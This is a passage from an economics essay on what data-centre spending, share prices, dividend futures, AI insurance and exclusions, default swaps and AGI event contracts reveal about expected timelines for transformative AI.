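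Share prices also depend on how much of a company today's shareholders will still own after the transition. Even without extinction or unlimited abundance, a company could issue so many new shares to pay for computing power that they end up with a small part of the business. A low price for AI shares is therefore weak evidence of long timelines.

### What spending on data centres implies

Company investment avoids some of these problems because analysts can see how much money companies commit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), counts capital investment among the forecasting inputs with predictive value, because investors have money at stake.

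Wachter and Wachter make the most detailed attempt to turn that spending into a growth forecast. They add up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, billions of dollars | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| As a share of US GDP | 0.6% | | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

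Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. This is only roughly comparable to the five companies' investment, some of which is spent abroad or on warehouses and offices.

#### The 2.7-fold boom

The central assumption is that the last dollar invested has a net present value of zero, meaning that its expected earnings, after discounting, just cover its cost. Companies add equipment until one more dollar of it earns the required return plus depreciation, which Wachter and Wachter set at 15% and 25% a year:

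$$\alpha\left(\frac{z}{K}\right)^{1-\alpha} = 0.15 + 0.25.$$

Here $K$ is the stock of AI equipment, $z$ is productivity in the AI sector, and $\alpha$ is capital's share of output, set at one third. If $z$ doubles, companies want twice as much equipment. The 15% required return affects how much equipment they want at any level of productivity but not the ratio between the two stocks, so an error in it doesn't change the estimated jump.

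At 25% depreciation, spending of $155 billion a year is just enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion, which they take as the starting point. Let $b$ be the factor by which productivity rises. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, companies have to replace worn-out equipment in the first year, expand the stock to $b$ times its original size, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Total spending over those years is $2,452 billion, so

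$$2{,}452 = 620\,(0.25 + b - 1 + 0.75\,b), \qquad b \approx 2.7.$$

About half of the money replaces old equipment in this calculation, and only about $1,050 billion expands the stock.

The estimate depends on several uncertain inputs. The 2027 figure makes up 44% of the total, and none of the companies had given formal guidance for that year. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, $b$ would be 2.4. If equipment lasted six years instead of four, it would be 2.3. If half of the 2022 spending was unrelated to AI and continued at the same level, it would be 4.4. Wachter and Wachter's slides give a range of 3.4 to 5.0 if companies expand their stock of equipment at the end of the period instead of the beginning, which fits the actual pattern of spending better.

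The productivity boom applies only to the AI sector, which produced about 3% of output before the boom. The boom alone adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. In the model, it justifies all the spending through 2027, even if AI never improves again. The spending is therefore evidence that managers expect AI to be a very good business, but they could spend this much without expecting transformative AI.

#### Two coin flips

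The larger growth figures come from Wachter and Wachter's assumption that 2029 and 2030 each have a 50% chance of bringing another boom of the same size. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event. Jessica Wachter describes it as a coin flip that stands for "nobody knows" in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026).

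| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI's share of output | Extra GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| "Transformative" | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| "Singularity" | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% |

These scenario names don't match the definition of transformative AI used for interest rates. Even the singularity scenario adds only about eight percentage points of growth a year on average between 2024 and 2030, and no scenario includes extinction. The paper's introduction gives a figure of about 40% for the singularity scenario, but the abstract and main results give 58%.

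Weighting the three scenarios by their probabilities gives an average gain of 26%. If the chance of a boom were 20% each year instead of 50%, the average would drop to 12%. Nothing in the investment data favours either figure.

The model helps show how far some industry forecasts go beyond current spending. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That is 22 times what they expect the AI sector to produce after 2027, and reaching it would take about three further booms, whereas their singularity scenario has two.

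#### The later probability

For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter use share prices. In May 2026 the S&P 500 cost about 94 times its yearly dividends, which is a dividend yield of 1.06%. They add a risk premium of 5% to the 30-year real yield of 2.7% and round the discount rate to 8%. The constant-growth formula then implies that dividends grow by about 7% a year. If all of this growth comes from booms that multiply productivity by 2.7, the annual probability $p$ of a boom satisfies

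$$p\,(2.7 - 1) = 0.07, \qquad p \approx 4\%.$$

This probability produces a wide range of outcomes. In the moderate scenario, AI adds an average of about 30% to GDP by 2050, and 80% of the simulated paths fall between 5% and 58%. In the singularity scenario, the average is 231% and the range is 58% to 440%. The most common result, in 44% of paths, is that no boom happens between 2030 and 2050.

The 4% figure is much less secure than the 2.7% one. A risk premium of 3% instead of 5% gives an implied probability of about 3%, and a premium of 8% gives about 6%. The higher premium is plausible because in Wachter and Wachter's model the possibility of AI booms can raise the premium by about three percentage points. Companies also return cash to shareholders by buying back shares. If net buybacks equal 1.5% of the index's value each year, dividends per share grow 1.5 percentage points faster than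 total dividends, and the implied probability drops to about 3.3%. The calculation also treats growth in the whole index as growth in the AI sector.

| Input or result | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, 2022–2025 | $155 billion rising to $381 billion | Company accounts |
| Spending, 2026 | $755 billion | Company forecasts, and analysts' estimates for Microsoft |
| Spending, 2027 | $1,090 billion | Wachter and Wachter's estimate, based on contracts and leases |
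| Net present value of the last dollar invested | Zero | Assumed |
| Depreciation of AI equipment | 25% a year | Assumed |
| Size of the first boom | 2.7 | Calculated from spending and the two assumptions above |
| Size of later booms | 2.7 | Assumed |
| Chance of a boom in 2029 and in 2030 | 50% each year | Assumed |
| Risk premium on shares | 5% | Assumed |
| Chance of a boom after 2030 | 4% a year | Calculated from the S&P 500 and the assumed premium |
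| Extra GDP by 2030 | 5% to 58% | Calculated from the boom sizes; the weights on the scenarios are assumed |

### Rivalry and overbuilding

Companies that overestimate their chances of winning a race for AI may together invest more than the winner will earn. Suppose the winner will earn profits worth $1 trillion, and each of five companies thinks it has a 40% chance of winning. Each is willing to invest up to $400 billion, so together they might spend $2 trillion. An analyst who assumed that the total investment would break even would infer that the winner will earn $2 trillion, twice as much as any of the companies thinks.

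Wachter and Wachter raise this objection themselves, citing a 1980 model of research races by Dasgupta and Stiglitz. In response, they repeat the calculation for each company, assuming it will be the only survivor. The required productivity boom is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle.

This is only a partial answer. Because the formula is linear, the combined figure of 2.7 is an average of the five company figures, weighted by their spending in 2022, so splitting up the total could never have made the required boom disappear. A sole surviving company could also earn much more from its equipment by taking its rivals' customers, which would add nothing to GDP. Wachter and Wachter accept that if some of the companies fail, the stock of equipment and the gain in GDP will both be smaller.

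Fear of losing an existing business can have the same effect. A search or cloud company might build data centres that earn very little if it would otherwise lose its customers to a rival. Its spending would then reflect a belief that AI will change which companies earn the profits, but not a view about whether AI will make the economy grow.

Managers could also be too optimistic, as they were about fibre-optic cable in the 1990s and as investors have to be for a boom to start in Caballero's model. In their slides, Wachter and Wachter therefore call 2.7 an upper bound on the true gain in productivity, but also a lower bound on the boom. Both can be true if the lower bound applies to what managers believe, because managers who expect to do better than break even must believe in a larger boom, whether or not they are right.

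Two other omissions, both discussed in the Capitol Forum interview, may bias the estimates in different directions. The model leaves out that cheaper AI could make the rest of the economy more productive, so its GDP figures may be too low. It also leaves out government rescues. If managers expect one, they need less confidence in AI to justify the same spending, so the inferred boom may be too large.

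The short life of the equipment matters most for estimating when transformative AI will arrive. If chips depreciate by 25% a year and buyers require a 15% annual return, about four fifths of a chip's value to its buyer comes from its first four years. Spending in 2026 is therefore mainly evidence of how much demand for AI managers expect until around 2030. Buildings and power connections last longer, but a company that expected AI to transform the economy in 2045 would have no reason to buy the chips for it now.

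### Shares as insurance against AI

Investors might pay a lot for AI shares because they fear AI. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, explores this possibility in a paper that AI agents wrote from Chen's page-and-a-half outline. Chen also supplied a set of tests, chose among several drafts and corrected a few errors by hand. According to the human-written preface, one proposition, about whether investors would want to block AI development, is wrong as stated. The results on share prices don't depend on it.

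In the model, a singularity is a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by 50%. But the gains go to founders and other owners of private AI companies, so the typical investor's share of consumption halves and their consumption falls by 25%. Dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level on publicly traded AI shares and to 1.2 times on other shares.

AI shares therefore pay out most when the investor is short of money. Chen sets $\gamma = 4$, so a dollar after the singularity is worth $0.75^{-4}$, or about 3.2, times as much to the investor as a dollar before it. A small probability of a singularity is enough to raise AI share prices a lot.

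| Annual chance of a singularity | Price-dividend ratio, AI shares | Price-dividend ratio, other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1%, with a fifth of singularities causing extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 |

The ratios are far below the actual S&P 500's ratio of 94, so only the differences among the ratios themselves are informative. The possibility of extinction lowers the price of AI shares because shareholders who die can't benefit from the insurance the shares provide.

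If investors could also buy stakes in the private companies, they could protect themselves fully, and most of the extra value of public AI shares would disappear. Government help would also reduce that extra value. Under Chen's formulas, the ratio for AI shares at a 1% chance of a singularity drops from 26.5 to 14.8 if the government taxes 10% of AI owners' consumption afterward and gives the proceeds to investors, with 5% of the money lost in the transfer. An observer might mistake this fall of almost half for a loss of faith in AI, when investors had only become more confident that the government would compensate them.

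In the same model, hope and fear can lead to the same price. The next table keeps Chen's assumptions about dividends but sets $\gamma = 1$ and leaves out extinction. Without any chance of a singularity, both kinds of share would cost 24 times their dividends.

| | Hopeful investors | Fearful investors |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of a singularity | 1% | 0.3% |
| Their own consumption if it happens | Rises by 50% | Falls by 25% |
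| Price-dividend ratio, AI shares | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| Price-dividend ratio, other shares | 22.9 | 25.1 |

The fearful investors think a singularity is less than a third as likely, but a dollar would be worth twice as much to them if it happened. An analyst who saw only the price of AI shares could not tell which group was buying, and could be wrong about the probability by a factor of three. The prices of other shares do differ between the two groups, with one above 24 and the other below. But to use that difference, the analyst would need to know what those shares would cost if nobody expected a singularity, which is the same baseline problem as with bonds.

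### Shares in AI labs

Until recently, outsiders could invest in the leading AI labs through a stock exchange only by buying shares in a large company such as Alphabet. Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June after presenting itself to investors as an AI-focused space company. OpenAI also filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June, without setting a date, and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, put its value at $852 billion.

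Anthropic's first day of trading shows how noisy such a price can be. The company sold its shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion (AP, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*). The shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company's value fell by roughly $260 billion between the opening and the close. Investors are unlikely to have changed their minds that much about the date of transformative AI in a few hours.

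A value of $1.5 trillion doesn't require transformative AI either. If shareholders want a return of 10% a year and receive no dividends for ten years, the company has to be worth about $3.9 trillion in 2036. If investors then pay 20 times yearly profits, those profits have to be about $195 billion. That would be an extraordinary success for a young company, but Apple and Alphabet each already earn more than $100 billion a year.

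The price also reflects how the company treats its shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance their interests against its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this. They might reasonably expect these aims to conflict most if AI became very powerful.

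The shares would also reveal little about the risk of extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* includes a mock risk factor for an AI lab's listing documents, which warns that the lab's products might cause civilisation to collapse. Investors who took such a warning seriously would gain nothing by selling the lab's shares and buying a supermarket's, because the collapse would make both worthless.

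Comparing price changes across assets looks more useful than studying a single share price. Nvidia's shares moved little around past model releases, but a lab's own shares should be more sensitive to its models. If a release raises one lab's shares and lowers its rivals', it has probably changed expectations about which lab will win. If it raises every lab's shares and long-term real yields, it has more likely raised expectations of economic growth. Economists will need many releases to separate these cases from noise, and Anthropic's shares have traded for only a few weeks.

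### Dividend futures

The price of a share combines dividends from every future year. When the S&P 500 costs 94 times its dividends, the constant-growth formula attributes only about a tenth of the price to the first ten years of dividends and half to dividends more than 70 years away. Such a price gives almost no information about whether investors expect growth to speed up in 2030 or in 2060.

Dividend futures separate the years. The buyer agrees today to pay a fixed sum for all the dividends that the companies in an index will pay in one particular year. The money changes hands only when that year is over, so interest rates largely drop out of the price. Apart from small effects of how exchanges settle the contracts, the futures price for year $n$ is

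$$F_n = \frac{E(M_n D_n)}{E(M_n)} = E(D_n) + \frac{\operatorname{cov}(M_n, D_n)}{E(M_n)},$$

where $M_n$ is the discount factor over $n$ years. The price is what investors expect the dividends to be, minus a deduction for risk, because dividends tend to be high when people are already rich.

Suppose an index pays dividends of 80 this year, and futures on its dividends are priced at 93 for five years from now and 125 for ten. These prices imply that risk-adjusted dividends will grow by 3.1% a year over the first five years and 6.1% a year over the next five. If the deduction for risk grows by two percentage points with each year until payment, investors expect dividends to grow by about 5% a year and then 8%. These rates include inflation because the contracts' payments aren't adjusted for it.

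The deduction can remove most of the effect that a small chance of explosive growth has on the futures price. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that the economy grows by 30% a year over the next decade and a 90% chance that it grows by 2% a year. Assume that dividends and consumption both grow with the economy, with $\gamma = 1$ and no inflation. Starting from 80, dividends after ten years would be 98 with slow growth and about 1,100 with fast growth, an average of 198. The futures price would be only 107, because investors would value an extra dollar much less after fast growth. An analyst who ignored the deduction would conclude that investors expected growth of 3% a year.

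The difference between 2% and 3% is still visible, and the same belief would also raise the ten-year real yield by about one percentage point. Comparing the yield with the futures price could help with the baseline problem. If the yield rose only because investors wanted a higher return on every long-dated asset, today's price of a distant dividend would fall and the futures price would stay roughly the same. A rise in both the yield and the futures price would fit expectations of faster growth better. Expectations of extinction would raise the yield without affecting the futures price, because they would reduce the top and bottom of the fraction by the same proportion.

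Exchanges list these contracts only about ten years ahead, and few people trade the longest ones, so their prices cannot show what investors expect of the 2040s. Dividends are also a poor measure of AI profits during a construction boom, when companies put their earnings into data centres. Amazon, the largest spender of the five, has traditionally paid no dividend, and the contracts don't count share buybacks. Investors could expect AI profits to grow enormously by 2036 without expecting companies to have paid out much of them.

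## Insurance premiums, credit protection and event contracts

Insurance policies, default swaps and event contracts pay only if a named event happens. That should make it easier to infer a probability from their prices than from share prices, which depend on everything that affects profits. But no one yet trades a contract that pays when transformative AI arrives, so an analyst has to use contracts on other events.

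| Contract | What triggers payment | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| AI liability policy | An AI system's error causes a loss | About a year |
| Cyber catastrophe bond | One cyber event costs an insurer more than a set amount | About three years |
| Annuity | The buyer is still alive | Decades |
| Default swap on a company building data centres | The company fails to pay its debts | Usually five years |
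| Event contract on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | OpenAI announces that it has built AGI | Up to about four years |

### How insurers build a premium

An insurer has to charge more than the claims it expects to pay. Roughly,

$$\text{premium} = L + kC + e + a,$$

where $L$ is the expected loss and $e$ is the insurer's expenses. $C$ is the capital the insurer sets aside for bad years, and $k$ is the extra yearly return its investors want for putting that capital at risk. The last term, $a$, is a loading for ambiguity, which insurers add when they don't trust their own estimate of $L$. Only $L$ depends directly on the probability of the event, and it also depends on how large the loss would be.

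The cost of capital can be much larger than the expected loss. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim, so expected claims are $10 million. If the claims are independent, 20 or fewer customers will claim in more than 99.5% of years, so the insurer needs about $10 million of capital beyond expected claims. If all the customers rely on one AI model and a flaw in it would make them all claim at once, the insurer needs $990 million. With $k$ at 8%, the premium before expenses and ambiguity rises from $10,800 to $89,200 per policy. An analyst who mistook the whole premium for expected loss would put the yearly chance of a claim at 8.9% instead of 1%.

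Ambiguity adds to the error. If an insurer's models put the chance of a claim anywhere between 0.5% and 3%, it may charge as if 3% were correct, even if its best guess is 1%.

### Inverting a catastrophe bond

Catastrophe bonds are the easiest insurance contracts to infer probabilities from because investors trade them and sellers publish an estimate of the risk. Investors put up money, which a special-purpose company holds in safe assets. The investors earn the interest on those assets plus a spread paid by the insurer that wants protection. If the named catastrophe happens, the insurer takes some or all of the money.

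The spread is usually several times the expected loss, which is the share of investors' money lost each year, on average. If investors typically demand a spread of two to four times the expected loss, a bond with a 6% spread has an expected loss of between 1.5% and 3% a year. The expected loss equals the yearly probability of the catastrophe only if investors would lose everything. If they would lose half their money on average, the probability is between 3% and 6%.

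Nobody seems to have issued a catastrophe bond on AI, but several insurers have issued them on cyberattacks. According to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*, the main market for these bonds grew from $785 million at the end of 2024 to $1.235 billion a year later. The largest deal, worth $300 million, protects the insurer Beazley until the end of 2028. The table takes the expected losses and spreads for that deal's three classes of notes from Artemis' *Beazley secures the biggest cyber cat bond so far*.

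| Class | Modelled expected loss | Spread | Spread divided by expected loss | Expected loss inferred from a multiple of 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 | 1.8% to 3.5% |
| B | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 | 2.3% to 4.5% |
| C | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 | 2.6% to 5.3% |

A multiple of two to four is reasonable for property bonds, whose multiple averaged 2.97 in 2025, but here it gives an expected loss above the modelled one in every class. Investors may not believe the modelled figure, though. They may demand 7% on the Class A notes because they dislike the risk, or because they think the model underestimates it.

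The multiple also changes over time. Artemis calculates that it averaged 10.71 on Beazley's 2024 bonds and 6.84 on the new ones. The modelled expected loss rose from 1.15% in 2024 to 1.39%, but an analyst who applied the old multiple to the new average spread of 8.83% would infer that it had fallen to 0.82%. The rating agency AM Best suggests that the multiple fell partly because insurers told investors more about their cyber business, which would lower the ambiguity loading without making attacks less likely.

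AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI disasters, with AI developers paying the spread. It assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a payment of 10% to 14%, five to seven times the expected loss. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to the proposal, a disaster large enough to trigger the bonds would probably also lower AI share prices, so investors would lose money at a bad time. That should make the multiple higher than for hurricane bonds, because hurricanes have little effect on share prices.

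The proposal also suggests that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators assume. But investors might refuse just because nobody can estimate the risk. Even if the bonds sold, their price would imply a probability only for the disaster specified in the contract, such as an AI-run attack on a power grid. That disaster could happen many years before transformative AI, or without it.

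### AI cover on sale in 2026

Companies can already buy some insurance against AI errors. Mosaic Insurance and Munich Re offer up to €15 million of cover that pays when an AI model misses an agreed accuracy target, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research body, describes an addition to AXA XL's cyber policies that insures companies developing their own generative AI against tampering with training data, accidental use of material without permission and some breaches of the EU's AI Act. The Chinese insurer PICC is trying out separate policies for copyright claims over AI output.

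Most companies have no AI-specific policy, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risks (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Many may have been relying on general policies that don't mention AI and therefore might cover it, which insurers call silent cover. The head of Testudo, a startup that insures generative AI, told S&P Global that traditional insurers worry about paying claims for a risk they don't really understand.

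The premiums for these products would be weak evidence about timelines even if insurers published them, because the lawsuits behind most claims involve ordinary commercial harm. A Gallagher study cited by Carrier Management (2026) found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025. The categories it lists are patents, copyright and personal injuries such as privacy violations. Insurers could expect many more such claims without expecting AI to transform the economy.

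### What exclusions are evidence for

Insurers are now adding clauses that exclude AI risks from general policies. This year the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Carrier Management describes three versions. The first removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a general liability policy, the second removes cover only for harms such as defamation, and the third applies to harm from products and completed work. The insurer Berkley wrote a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. The law firm Jones Day (2026) expects the ISO wording to spread widely because the industry relies heavily on ISO forms.

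It's less clear how many customers have lost cover. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", reports on an analysis of more than 40,000 forms that insurers filed with state regulators between January and 21 April. About 38% were exclusions of some kind, and AI was a leading subject. But insurers often file a form to have the option of using it, then apply it only to some customers, or to none.

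The filings suggest that insurers are more worried about very large losses than about frequent small claims. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a customer's ordinary cover runs out. An insurer worried mainly about frequent small claims would have started with the ordinary policies. The Royal Gazette quotes a warning from the broker Gallagher Re that a flaw in one widely used model could lead to claims from thousands of unrelated businesses.

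An exclusion doesn't show that insurers think a loss is likely. In the example with 1,000 customers and one AI model, the insurer needs to charge $89,200 to cover an expected loss of $10,000. Few customers would pay that, so the insurer might as well exclude the risk, even though the chance of a claim is only 1% a year. Motor insurers cover frequent accidents because they are mostly independent and there are decades of data on them.

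Counting exclusions doesn't help much either. Seven insurers made over 60% of the filings, and the analysts who compiled the data attribute the similar wording to ISO's influence, so many matching exclusions may reflect one drafting decision. Liberty Mutual and AXA together made almost 28% of the filings, yet AXA's subsidiary AXA XL sells cover for generative AI. An insurer may exclude AI from a general policy in order to charge separately for covering it.

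### Why nobody can insure against extinction

An insurance policy against human extinction would be worth nothing however likely extinction was, because no one would be left to pay the claim or receive the money. The same is true of any other asset that pays out only after extinction.

Someone who fears extinction can instead take money now and promise to repay it if humanity survives. Suppose a pessimist receives 100 today and owes 200 in ten years. If the safe interest rate would otherwise be 4%, the repayment is worth 135 today if humanity is certain to survive. The deal benefits the pessimist if the chance of extinction within ten years is above 26%, and benefits the lender if it is below that. The agreed terms would give some information about both parties' beliefs. But this contract is a loan at 7.2% a year, so it provides the same kind of evidence as interest rates, with the added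 risk that the pessimist survives and doesn't repay.

### Annuities and life insurance

Annuities look promising because they last for decades and depend on survival. The buyer pays a lump sum, and the insurer pays a yearly income for as long as the buyer lives. Before expenses and profit, an annuity paying 1 a year costs

$$A = \sum_{t} q_t B_t,$$

where $B_t$ is today's price of a safe bond that pays 1 in year $t$, and $q_t$ is the chance that the buyer is alive that year, given that humanity is. The insurer can hold the bonds to meet its future payments. Expected extinction therefore affects the annuity's price only through bond prices, and the annuity adds no further information about it.

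The price depends on how long people will live if humanity survives, which AI might change by improving medicine. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table uses a constant yearly death rate for the buyer, so the price is about one divided by the sum of the real yield and the death rate.

| Assumption | Real yield | Yearly death rate | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3% | 5% | 12.5 |
| Investors expect a 0.5% yearly chance of extinction | 3.5% | 5% | 11.8 |
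| Healthier people buy annuities | 3% | 4% | 14.3 |
| Medicine halves the death rate | 3% | 2.5% | 18.2 |

People who expect to live long have more reason to buy an annuity, so insurers set prices for longer-than-average lives. In this example, that selection effect raises the price by 14%, more than twice the change caused by the chance of extinction. Life insurance attracts people who expect to die sooner, so insurers ask about health before selling it.

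Regulation also makes these prices less informative about AI timelines. Supervisors require insurers to hold reserves based on cautious assumptions about mortality, which come mostly from past deaths. An insurer whose managers privately expected AI to cure ageing in 2040, or to kill everyone, would have little freedom to build that view into its prices. If people are expected to live longer, annuities should become more expensive and life insurance cheaper, but a new drug unrelated to AI would have the same effect.

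### Default swaps on companies building data centres

Investors trade default swaps on AI companies much more actively than they trade insurance on AI itself. On 4 December 2026 the yearly cost of insuring Oracle's debt for five years reached a record 384.87 basis points, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. With a recovery of 40%, which spinelcapital (2026), in *What the Bond Market Knows*, calls the standard assumption, the swap formula gives

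$$\lambda \approx \frac{0.0385}{1-0.40} = 6.4\%$$

a year and a 28% chance of default within five years. The chance would be 22% if bondholders recovered 20%, and 40% if they recovered 60%. These are risk-neutral probabilities, and investors' own estimates are probably lower, because a default by Oracle would probably come at a bad time for anyone who owns technology shares.

Some other AI-related companies' debt costs much more to insure than Oracle's. KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, a Reuters report from mid-October, puts the cost at 288 basis points for Oracle, 424 for the AI investor SoftBank and more than 1,000 for CoreWeave, which runs data centres and owes nearly $50 billion. At 1,000 basis points and the same 40% recovery, the chance of default within five years is about 60%.

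These prices only partly reflect doubts about AI. Oracle's swaps reached their December record as investors worried about its AI spending, and its shares fell after reports that OpenAI, a major customer, had missed its quarterly revenue goal by nearly 20%. But Oracle could also default if AI succeeds and customers prefer a rival of OpenAI that rents its computers elsewhere.

Suppose Oracle has a 50% chance of defaulting within five years if demand for AI disappoints, the same chance if demand booms but rivals win the business, and a 6% chance if its own customers do well. Each row below then gives a 28% chance of default.

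| | AI disappoints | AI booms, rivals win | AI booms, Oracle's customers win | Total chance of an AI boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical investors | 45% | 5% | 50% | 55% |
| Optimistic investors | 5% | 45% | 50% | 95% |

Delays could also cause a default, even if Oracle's customers want all the computing power it can supply. 杨, in *甲骨文CDS利差创历史新高*, describes Morgan Stanley's warning that one of Oracle's Wisconsin sites may not have enough electricity until mid-2028. Oracle might then have to buy chips for several sites at about the same time, just as a $9.4 billion construction loan for a Texas site falls due. If expectations of fast AI growth also raised interest rates, as the smoothing rule predicts, replacing that loan would cost more.

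Comparing companies can narrow down the possible explanations, as it can with shares. In October the prices of swaps on Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also reached records, though they were much lower than Oracle's. That fits a general worry about AI profits better than a transfer of business from Oracle to these companies, but a general rise in borrowing would also raise swap prices.

### Betting on an announcement of AGI

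Event contracts come closest to a direct bet on an AI timeline. A "Yes" contract pays 1 dollar if the event happens by a deadline, and a "No" contract pays 1 dollar if it doesn't. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists contracts at 15% for before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030. These prices convert into hazard rates in the same way as swap spreads. Taken at face value, they imply about a 13% chance of the event in each year from 2027 to 2029, if it hasn't already happened.

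The contract, however, pays if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, and the listing names OpenAI as the source for settling it. If Anthropic or Google built AGI and OpenAI did not, holders of "Yes" would get nothing. OpenAI might also announce AGI using a generous definition, or build it without announcing it.

Two different beliefs can therefore produce a price of 44%. Traders might see a 50% chance that OpenAI builds AGI in time, with an 80% chance of an announcement if it does and 8% if it doesn't. Or they might see a 25% chance, with an 80% chance of an announcement if it does and 32% if it doesn't. Neither belief would give the probability of transformative AI, since the contract doesn't require economic growth to change.

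Some of these contracts attract little money. For a similar contract with a deadline at the end of 2026, Struct shows total trading of $78,000 by 504 traders, with an average transaction of about $23, and liquidity (the money available for others to trade against) of $9,139. One person with a few thousand dollars could move such a price noticeably. The last price will also be out of date if nobody trades after news comes out.

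#### From a price to an interval

Traders also tie up their money until the contract pays. Suppose "Yes" costs 40 cents, pays one dollar in four years if the event happens, and earns no interest, while a safe investment earns 4% a year. The 40 cents would have grown to $0.40 \times 1.04^4 = 0.47$ dollars by the payment date, so the purchase breaks even only if the chance of the event is about 47%, before any adjustment for risk.

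The buyer of "No" faces the same problem. "No" costs 0.60, which would have grown to 0.70 in the safe investment, so it is worth buying only if the chance of the event is below 30%. Anyone who puts the chance between 30% and 47% does better by keeping the money in the safe investment. The adjusted figure of 47% is therefore the break-even point only for buyers of "Yes", and a trader who declines to buy "Yes" at 0.40 may still think the event has a chance of 40% or more. An exchange could remove this gap by paying the full market interest rate on the money it holds.

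Prices for buying and selling also differ. Let $b$ be the highest price anyone offers for "Yes" (the bid), $a$ the lowest price at which anyone will sell it (the ask), and $f$ the fee per contract. A person who believes the probability is $p$ gains by buying "Yes" if

$$p > (a+f)(1+r)^T,$$

and gains by buying "No" if

$$1-p > (1-b+f)(1+r)^T.$$

The next table applies these conditions to a made-up contract with a bid of 0.36, an ask of 0.44 and a fee of one cent. Each row adds one more cost.

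| Costs included | Beliefs at which a person would not trade |
|---|---|
| None, using the midpoint of 0.40 | Only 40% exactly |
| Gap between bid and ask | 36% to 44% |
| Fee | 35% to 45% |
| Four years without interest at 4% | 24% to 53% |

A probability of 24% to 53% over four years is equivalent to a constant yearly hazard of 6.6% to 17%. Lost interest widens the range far more than the fee does, and it matters more for distant deadlines, which are the most useful for inferring long timelines. With three months left, either buyer would lose less than one cent of interest per contract.

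This range is still risk-neutral. If traders expected a dollar to be worth half as much to them after AGI as without it, a risk-neutral probability of 47% would mean they believed the probability was 64%. The adjustment is probably much smaller for a contract on an announcement, because an announcement by OpenAI would not in itself make most traders much richer.

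## Whether traders would correct a price that ignored AI

A few thousand dollars can move the price of an event contract on AGI, while moving the yield on long government bonds takes billions. But even a perfect method of inferring beliefs from bond yields would show only what investors believe, and investors can be wrong. In their January 2023 post, Chow and colleagues wrote that long-term real rates were low either because transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in the next 30 to 50 years or because markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come, in which case anyone who knew better could profit.

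The economist Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970 that nobody can test whether a price is right without a model of what the right price would be. Low yields alongside imminent AI could therefore mean that the smoothing rule is wrong, rather than that traders have ignored AI. In that case, a trader who was right about AI could still lose money betting on higher rates.

### The case for trusting the price

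Chow and colleagues prefer the first explanation because of the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), which holds that prices already reflect all public information. If long rates should be three percentage points higher, investors are passing up large profits in one of the world's most heavily traded markets. In a September 2025 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin adds that a price reflects the views of the marginal trader, who is undecided between buying and selling. People who have studied a question for years tend to bet more on it, so this trader is probably better informed than the average investor.

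Market prices have sometimes revealed surprising information. After the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen by 461% while shares in producers of other candidate metals were flat. He correctly concluded that the bomb used lithium, a fact that was then secret. Forecasting AI is different because nobody knows what it will do in 2050, whereas some people already knew what the bomb contained.

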